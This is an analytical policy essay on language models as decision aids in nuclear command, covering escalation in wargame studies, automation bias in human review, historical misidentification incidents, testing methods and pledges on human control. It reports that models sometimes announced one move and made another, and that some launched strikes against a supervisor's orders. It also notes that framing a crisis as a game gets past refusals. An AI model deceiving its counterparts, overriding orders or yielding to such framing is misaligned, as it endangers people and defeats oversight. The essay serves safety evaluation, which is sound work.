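In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play out whole crises as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

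Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The menu included eight concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. (Payne gives the same 95 per cent figure for games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which stops short of using a weapon.)

The 95 per cent figure is the share of games with at least one nuclear use, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 9 per cent chance of resulting in nuclear use, about 95 per cent of games would include at least one (1 − 0.91³¹). At 2 per cent per decision, roughly the highest rate in the benchmark, 47 per cent of games still would. Decisions within a game affect one another, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows that the two studies' results are closer than they look.

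Payne's count of tactical use also appears to include two options that only threaten a strategic strike. He mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Leaving those out could lower the count from 20 games to as few as 17.

Accidents raised the totals further. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, even just a signal, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe, never milder. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and objects that Payne's totals treat them as the models' own behaviour. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two an accident turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. The objection is fair, although GPT-5.2's original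 choices, a final nuclear warning and a campaign of several nuclear strikes, were still worrying.

The rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. In one scenario, players were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Conceding was therefore usually a losing move, so the models' refusal to concede is weak evidence of how they would advise a government that could survive a compromise.

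The effect of deadlines is more informative, because the territory rule was the same with and without them. By Payne's count, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and all eight of its deadline games. The deadline games also had different storylines, some more frightening, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a tester who ran only the open-ended games would have thought GPT-5.2 much safer than it was.

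Payne's games also tested prediction, which Robert Peters wants AI to do for planners. The models' forecasts were fairly close to the opponent's actual move between 51 and 66 per cent of the time. Some of the worst mistakes came at the decisive moment. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes that turn. A good average record from the quieter turns would have made planners too confident in the forecast.

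### How the question changes the answer

Both of these studies and Touchent's (2026) *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* tested GPT-5.2. The model's results show how strongly the test format affects its answers.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses for a real country | Under 2% of answers |
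| Payne, no deadline | Choose one of 30 actions each turn | In 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same | In 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move of a game against a rival that can't retaliate | 93–100% of answers |

Touchent tested nine models, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. Each model advised an invented country that had nuclear weapons and whose rival had none. The prompt fixed the first nine rounds, and the model chose the tenth move on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (launch). According to the prompt, the country's leaders expected it to win. The prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics.

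In one scenario the country was already winning, so a launch was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of runs in English, but never in Japanese. Touchent then added an instruction to reason in a particular language:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

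The English result may matter more for a military than the drop in Japanese, which attracted the headline. Telling the model to reason only in English, the language of the prompt, raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. An engineer might add such an instruction to make the advice easier to audit, without knowing that it could more than double the launch rate.

Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when it was already winning, while GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs in every language.

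The share of nuclear answers also varied with the country the models advised. In the benchmark, it averaged 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

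*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test on a personal website, reports results for which doctrine is a less convincing explanation. The model had to decide whether to save 1,000 civilians on its own side by striking a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States, but never struck the United States when it played China in the same text with the names swapped. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern, so a buyer couldn't assume that two models from the same company would give similar advice.

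Pressure had a smaller effect in the benchmark than in Payne's games. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM. They had no significant effect on the other five models.

### What has changed since 2024

Early experiments had already found that language models escalated conflicts and made inconsistent decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models act for countries in a simulated conflict. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Shrivastava and colleagues tested models that wrote their own responses to a military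 crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues, rewording the prompt or running it again changed the models' decisions.

Newer models reason at greater length about an opponent's credibility, and in Payne's games they sometimes announced one move and made another. Better reasoning has not clearly made them safer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, in which stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. Some of the models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

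Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied harm below the nuclear threshold by running 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models chose actions over several turns, and Drinkall measured how many civilian targets they struck and how much civilian harm they accepted. All three broke the legal rule against attacking civilian objects. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The average harm score of the models' strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after the first few turns would have missed the more harmful later strikes.

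These experiments use different rules and measures, so they can't show whether models as a group have become more or less warlike. But the 2026 benchmark found that newer models are still inconsistent.

### From a game to a real crisis

A model might recommend a launch in a fictional scenario but not in a real war. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The game framing makes the launch rates poor forecasts of real advice. But it also shows that a user can get around a refusal by calling the crisis a game, and militaries regularly run exercises. The models almost never refused in the benchmark, which named real countries.

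A fixed list of answers can leave out the one a model would otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues checked for this by rerunning a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, where they proposed conditional cooperation instead. Most of the alternatives they proposed across all four subjects were close to an answer already on the list. The fixed list therefore distorted the arms control results considerably and the escalation results less.

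*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. Models that set their own goals avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The designers ran each version only a few times. The models also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which might help explain why they escalated less than Payne's models.

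Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the cause is the models' training texts. Published nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. The models' goals could also be a cause, because a goal of winning might make a model more likely to apply what it learned from those texts. If so, the same problem could occur in military use, where commanders would also give a decision aid goals and deadlines.

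**Human players.** Payne calls the rate of nuclear use in his games high by historical standards, but no historical leader faced the rules of those games. People might also have escalated under them, and neither his study nor the benchmark included human players. Panda and Reddie say that, anecdotally, data from war games also overstate the willingness to use nuclear weapons. In the most direct comparison, from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave both models and national security experts a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. Touchent quotes them as finding that the models "can be more aggressive", while Payne summarizes the result more strongly, saying that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

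A model that a company has adapted for the military may behave differently from a public chatbot. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, a Meta model that Scale AI adapted for planning and analysing adversaries. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says that AI should not make nuclear decisions. Extra training could make a military model more cautious or less likely to refuse. Results from public models can't show which, so the seller should have to test the version it wants to deploy.

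These objections defeat the claim that AI would use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of real crises, and they leave it unclear whether models are more warlike than people. They are much weaker against the finding that a model can answer the same crisis differently each time. A model that gives conflicting advice on an identical fictional question is faulty, whatever it would do in a real war. The finding that models differ greatly from one another also still holds, so replacing one model with another could change the advice a government receives without anyone intending it.

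### How to test a proposed decision aid

If a company offered a tool that drafts a page of options for the president's advisers, a useful test would cover the whole tool, including its standing instructions and the documents it can search. The tool would write a normal page instead of answering a multiple-choice question. Specialists would then record what each page recommended, whether it included waiting as an option, and whether it reported the uncertainty in the evidence. They would not know which version of a case had produced each page.

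The test cases should come in pairs. In some pairs, only an irrelevant detail would differ, such as the order of the reports, and the advice should stay the same. In others, an important fact would differ, such as whether radar had confirmed a launch, and the advice should change. A tool that always recommended waiting would pass the first kind of pair and fail the second. Some pairs should differ only in whether the prompt describes the crisis as an exercise or a real event. These would show whether the label affects the tool's advice, though they can't prove how it would behave in a real war.

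The number of runs should depend on how rare a dangerous answer has to be. If a tool gives no dangerous answers in 30 runs, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 runs without a dangerous answer, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000. These limits apply only to cases like the ones tested, so testers should repeat the runs for each type of crisis, with and without a deadline.

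Experienced officers should work through a sample of the same cases without the tool, to show how much human decisions vary. Another group should work through them with the tool, because its effect depends on how officers respond to its advice. The military should decide before the test which results would rule the tool out. Experts often disagree about the right answer in a nuclear crisis, so without criteria set in advance, the military could excuse almost any failure.

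A passing result would apply only to the version tested, so the military would have to repeat the whole test if the supplier replaced the language model.

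## Testing whether human review catches errors

Most of the low and medium risk ratings for AI in NC3 are based on the assumption that a person will catch the software's mistakes. A military can test whether people do catch them, however a law or policy defines human control.

Suppose an officer has to approve a language model's summary of a missile warning before it goes to the president's advisers. The officer needs four things to catch a mistake, and any of them can be missing:

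- **Time.** The summary takes 30 seconds to read, and the conference starts in 40.
- **Independent information.** The officer sees the summary but not the sensor data behind it.
- **Skill.** The officer has the radar data but has only ever worked from summaries.
- **Authority to refuse.** The officer can object, but the system sends the summary after a minute anyway. Or approval takes one click, while a refusal means explaining the delay to a general.

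In each case a human is formally in the loop, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that people who defer too much to AI can go from making a decision to watching the software make it.

### How much review is worth

A model that errs in 2 per cent of its outputs makes 20 errors in every 1,000. The number that gets through depends on the share that reviewers catch. The catch rates below are invented.

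| Model's error rate | Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors left in 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 2 (0.2%) |
| 2% | 30%, under time pressure | 14 (1.4%) |
| 0.5% | 30%, under time pressure | 3.5 (0.35%) |

In the second row, time pressure makes the result seven times worse. The model's accuracy is unchanged, so testing the model alone would not reveal this. In the third row, the military has bought a model that makes a quarter as many errors, but hurried reviewers still let through more errors than careful reviewers did with the worse model.

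The calculation leaves out correct outputs that reviewers reject. If the careful reviewers also rejected 5 per cent of the 980 correct outputs, they would discard 49 correct outputs while removing 18 wrong ones. That might be acceptable for maintenance forecasts, but in early warning one of the 49 could be a warning of a real attack.

Time pressure can also do harm without changing how often reviewers catch errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, where the important threshold was 25 per cent. In 38 of 560 estimates made with AI (about 7 per cent), they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they corrected a mistake of their own. Under time pressure, they abandoned correct judgements about as often, but their errors were larger.

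### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest military experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, described as well tested or still in testing, and its advice was right or wrong at random.

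People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer after receiving its advice. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

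The experiment is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems, because those rates include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustments for differences such as age and practice scores. As shares of all the trials analysed, the figures were 3.9 and 9.0 per cent. Cadets also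 changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still being tested, while civilians barely distinguished between the two.

This result is encouraging, and military training may partly explain it. But the cadets were students earning a little course credit, not officers on a night shift, and the civilians had done the task three years earlier.

The study's other main finding, that both groups rejected correct AI advice in 44 to 45 per cent of trials, is less convincing. It would make distrust far more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. However, their 516 cadet trials are close to the total for easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524), and the AI should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those. The count therefore seems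 to include trials in which participants kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Experience helped, but the share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists. Warning software that had been right for years might build more trust than ten correct suggestions did.

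*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of advice from a language model. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably nearer 28. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better unaided.

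Better design can recover some of the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 doctors and a newer ChatGPT model. Some of them saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The traffic light worked as a second opinion, so a similar signal would help a warning officer only if the other models did not make the same mistake.

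Written explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong advice and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Human review may therefore work less well for forecasts of what an adversary will do, which are hard to check.

### Distrust, and what happened aboard USS Vincennes

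Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good output. False alarms are a common cause, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), and missile warning produces a great many. People may also penalise machine advisers more heavily than human ones with the same error rate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research that found this, but notes that the evidence is mixed.

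Distrust is hard to distinguish from other reasons for not using good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that giving doctors a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors using conventional resources. The doctors may have distrusted the model or not known how to get the best answers from it.

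The same difficulty affects the best-known military example. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

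Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the case as an example of distrust and say the crew rejected the system's output. According to the more cautious 2024 account, the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the crew misread the display, they had not decided to distrust it, and a more trusting crew could have made the same mistake.

The Vincennes case is stronger evidence about stress than about distrust. The frightened crew failed to take in accurate data, even though the Navy had trained its crews to make these identifications themselves. The case also doesn't show that ships should fire automatically, because we can't tell from one disaster how often crews are right to overrule the software.

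### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements, nine of them against Iraqi ballistic missiles. In the other two, which killed three airmen, Patriots shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as a radar-seeking missile and a US Navy F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile.

An Army investigation of the human side of these incidents traced them to decisions made years earlier. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. Crews practised routine drills instead, in a culture of "trusting the system without question", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

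Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified aircraft. Hawley later wrote, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

Automation bias was only part of the problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from enemies had performed very poorly. Patriot batteries also had weak communications with other air-defence units and sometimes with their own headquarters. A British report on the Tornado, described by The Register (2004), said the Patriot crew lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft. An operator who suspected an error might therefore have had no way to confirm it.

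Enemy missiles were also rare compared with friendly flights. Patriot engaged nine of them while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, a ratio of more than 4,000 sorties per missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. The crews' training and largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, when trusting the software would have made more sense.

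Patriot also provides some evidence on loss of skill. An Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had "atrophied". The choice of training caused that loss, but AI could have the same effect on warning officers if it did their analysis every day and they only approved it. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, argues that such a job also wears down attention, because nobody can concentrate for long while doing almost nothing.

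### Petrov's judgement

Stanislav Petrov had reasons to believe the satellite warning he dismissed in September 1983. Three weeks earlier, as Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None*, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and the country was on alert for retaliation. Petrov later told interviewers that he doubted the warning because he did not fully trust the new system and because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than the five missiles it showed.

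Petrov could question the alarm without another sensor by comparing the small number of missiles it reported with what he knew of nuclear strategy. An officer who had only ever approved software output might not have thought to do this. But the same reasoning would have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles. Distrust of a new system, meanwhile, justifies doubting an alarm only if the system is unreliable.

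Petrov's decision shows that a person can stop a machine's error from going further, but nobody knows how many other officers would have passed the alarm on. A military that relies on its officers to catch false alarms needs to measure how many of them can.

### How to test officers and software together

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Experiments with aircraft pictures or mammograms therefore can't show how often officers would catch errors in missile warning. To measure that, the military has to test its own officers with the software they would use.

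Officers could work through simulated warnings on equipment not connected to the live system. They would do some shifts unaided and others with the tool, using different cases each time. Some shifts should come at the end of a long night or allow half the usual time, since the Federation of American Scientists recommends testing with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Testers would plant errors in the tool's output, then record how many the officers caught, how many correct outputs they rejected and how long they took.

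The test should compare officers using the tool with both unaided officers and the tool alone. If they do worse than unaided officers, the tool is harmful, however accurate it is on its own. If they do worse than the tool alone, they are probably overruling it too often or in the wrong cases.

The trials with ChatGPT put errors in half the cases. Officers who met that many would soon start checking everything, and the test would make review look better than it is. At a realistic error rate of 2 per cent, planting 300 errors requires 15,000 outputs. If each takes two minutes to review, that is 500 hours of work, or ten hours each for 50 officers. If the officers caught 270 of the 300 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true catch rate would be about 86 to 93 per cent. If they caught 27 of 30 in a smaller test, the interval would be about 73 to 98 per cent. Both intervals would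 be somewhat wider in practice, because some officers are better than others.

Testers should plant plausible errors, preferably from the tool's own past failures, because obvious ones would make the reviewers look better than they are. Some should be omissions, such as a missile that appears in the radar data but not in the tool's summary. The West Point experiment could not measure how people handle omissions. Stein (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a presentation on nuclear safety reviews, that reviewers may treat a system's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. The cases should also include surprises that nobody has briefed the officers about, as the Defense Science Board recommended for Patriot crews.

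Spotting an error doesn't help if the reviewer approves the output anyway, so in some tests a senior officer should press for quick approval of a flawed output. Testers would record whether the reviewer still refused and whether the refusal stopped the message.

The same tests can compare ways of working. Officers could, for example, record their own judgement from the sensor data before they see the tool's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Recording a judgement first takes time, so the tests should show whether officers can still do it when a missile is 15 minutes away.

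To detect loss of skill, testers need to measure how well officers work unaided before the tool arrives, and again at least once a year. A few crews should keep working without the tool for comparison, because a fall in scores might also come from a change in training or staff. Officers who join after the tool arrives have no earlier score, so testers can compare them with previous recruits at the same stage. If scores fall, officers need regular shifts without the tool.

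### What the tests cannot reproduce

Officers in an exercise know that no missiles are coming. Even if they are tired and hurried, they do not believe that their families could die within half an hour, and nobody knows whether that belief would make them more careful or more willing to accept what the screen shows. Not telling them it is an exercise would be more realistic, but the 1979 false alarm showed that this would be far too dangerous.

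Tests are also much shorter than an officer's career. An officer in a ten-hour test expects something to happen, while a real attack might come after 20 years in which every alarm was false. Testers can occasionally plant errors in long, dull training shifts, but they can't recreate a career of false alarms.

An adversary could study what officers check and design a deception to pass those checks, causing errors that are harder to catch than any the testers planted. A separate team can play the adversary in a test, but it may not think of the same tricks.

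National leaders are the hardest people to test. A president is unlikely to spend ten hours reviewing planted errors, and a stand-in may react differently. The results for warning officers therefore can't show whether a president would notice a mistake that the officers missed.

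## Deciding whether to approve a use: rules, evidence and limits

Once a military has tested an AI tool, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough to install it. Public rules offer little guidance on that decision. Most concern who may order a launch, and they would permit nearly all the high-risk uses in the earlier steps, such as using a language model to summarise a live missile warning.

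### American law and policy

The American law that most directly addresses this use of AI is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. In it, Congress welcomed AI that could make strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure. But it also declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether through the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when people execute the president's decisions.

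Section 1638 therefore covers more than the launch decision. A classifier that could approve a forged order would clearly conflict with it. But the section does not mention the quality of the information a president receives, and it sets no test, deadline or penalty. An approver could cite it against an obviously dangerous proposal but would find little guidance in it for a difficult case. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a list of national commitments last reviewed in July 2026, cites no later American statute.

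STRATCOM also describes its plans in a yearly posture statement to Congress. The statements are not binding, but they show how quickly its position has changed. In 2025, General Cotton still wrote of bridging a gap towards adopting AI (*Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*). In March 2026, his successor, Admiral Correll, wrote that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). That mission also includes conventional strikes and electronic warfare, so the sentence does not prove that the nuclear warning chain uses machine learning, but it does suggest that the commander regards adoption as largely settled.

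### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement about human control. The Arms Control Association lists none from Israel or North Korea. The last column of this table applies the main statements to a language model that summarises missile warnings for officers.

| Who and when | What people must control | Would it restrict the summariser? |
|---|---|---|
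| United Kingdom, June 2022 | Nuclear weapons, through political leaders | No |
| France, United Kingdom and United States, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Perhaps |
| China and United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| China, November 2025 | Relevant weapons systems, with humans ultimately responsible | No |
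| India, February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons | No |
| United States, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Perhaps |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Unclear |

Pakistan has also said that it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Most of these promises address the fear that a machine will start a nuclear war, which New Paradigms Forum says is what most people think of first when they hear about AI and nuclear weapons. Only the word "informing" clearly covers warning and intelligence, and a government could still argue that an officer reading the summary counts as human involvement.

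The United States has also changed the wording of its promise to keep a human in the loop. In 2022 the promise covered "all actions critical to" informing the president, and in 2026 it covered "informing" the president "in all cases". Read strictly, the 2022 wording requires a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the 2026 wording. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 text as a reaffirmation, and the difference may only be loose drafting.

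Kimball notes that the first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but that the published versions left it out.

### The UN vote and the 2026 conferences

The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems themselves, which would include warning and communications, and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice. The resolution has political weight but is not legally binding.

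The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. France and the United Kingdom thus opposed a text that took note of their own pledge. China was not among the nine, so it must have abstained, because Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against.

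Washington's reasons for objecting are less clear. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes American diplomats who feared "centralized control over a critical technology", but they were explaining their vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general.

In spring 2026, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) met in New York for their five-yearly review. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports unusually broad early support for language on human control of nuclear command, including from Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and the drafters dropped it. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the issue as a bargaining chip. That is possible, but the only objection they describe came from Russia, and the United States repeated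 its own pledge that same month.

The deletion made no legal difference because the conference adopted no final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure largely to a dispute over Iran. A more practical loss was a plan to discuss the nuclear-weapon states' national reports in person at the next review in 2031. Other governments could have used that discussion to ask what "decisive role" or "in the loop" means.

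By July 2026, China and the United States had not publicly built on their 2024 statement. That month, the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting human control into practice. At the NPT conference, the United States proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability. A Chinese official replied that China had "no interest" in them and that Washington was trying to shift its own responsibilities onto others.

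The General Assembly put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of its 2026 session. India told a UN disarmament debate in October that such use "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

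### What human control means

Global Issues' *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) reports that governments agree on human control in principle but not on how to define it or put it into practice. The Pentagon has defined "in the loop" since 2012, but only for weapons, where it means that an operator must select specific targets and authorise the attack. This definition does not fit an officer reading a summary, because the officer neither selects targets nor authorises an attack.

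Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it, and it objects to words such as "reliability" and "explainability" for the same reason. It has a point, since a state can claim to satisfy almost any undefined term. But Russia's own promise of a "decisive role" for human judgement is no clearer. It is hard to say whether that promise would cover the Perimeter system, in which software could pass launch authority to an official in a bunker.

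Suppose a language model's summary describes an attack that isn't happening, an officer approves it in ten seconds, and the president orders a strike. A person made the decision, which satisfies the Chinese–American statement. People also helped inform the president, and somebody is clearly responsible. A useful definition would have to depend on whether the officer had a realistic chance of finding the error.

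A military could set such a standard by requiring officers to catch, for example, 95 per cent of planted errors in the time a real warning would allow. Rival governments would probably not accept the standard in a treaty, because proving compliance would mean showing each other how to deceive their warning officers.

### Why outsiders cannot check

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) points out that even if every nuclear-armed state promised human control, there would be no simple way to verify it. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to check what software a command post is running.

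Inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret computers. Even if they got access and watched an officer approve an order in a demonstration, the state could install a different program after they left or have a separate wartime setting. A person at a console might also have no information except what the software supplied.

Kimball proposes "firebreaks" that would be somewhat easier to inspect. One would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch systems. An inspector can more easily confirm that no cable connects them than predict how a model will behave. The firebreak would stop software from triggering a launch directly, but a person could still relay a false warning from one system to the other.

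Another of his firebreaks would ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans. The ban would be clear, but it would also rule out some low-risk uses, such as checking weapon assignments in peacetime, when planners have weeks to review the results.

Domestic checks are more realistic. Auditors with the right clearances can read the logs, rerun the tests and see whether officers ever reject the software's output. These checks would let a government see whether it was keeping its own promise, though they would not reassure a rival.

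### What suppliers' terms add

An AI company can refuse uses that the law permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists, who thought companies should set voluntary red lines against giving AI launch authority. Those red lines would leave the same gap as the governments' pledges.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that month left a similar gap. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Neither position would necessarily have kept a language model out of missile warning if a person read its output. The Pentagon later ordered its suppliers to stop using Claude, which suggests that a company's refusal may only send the customer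 to a competitor.

The approver should treat a supplier's terms as an extra limit and read the signed contract, which may differ from the supplier's public policy. The contract needs to specify whether the supplier can change or withdraw the model, and how much notice the military would get. If the model runs on an isolated network, the supplier may be unable to check whether the military is keeping to the terms.

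### Estimating the chance of disaster

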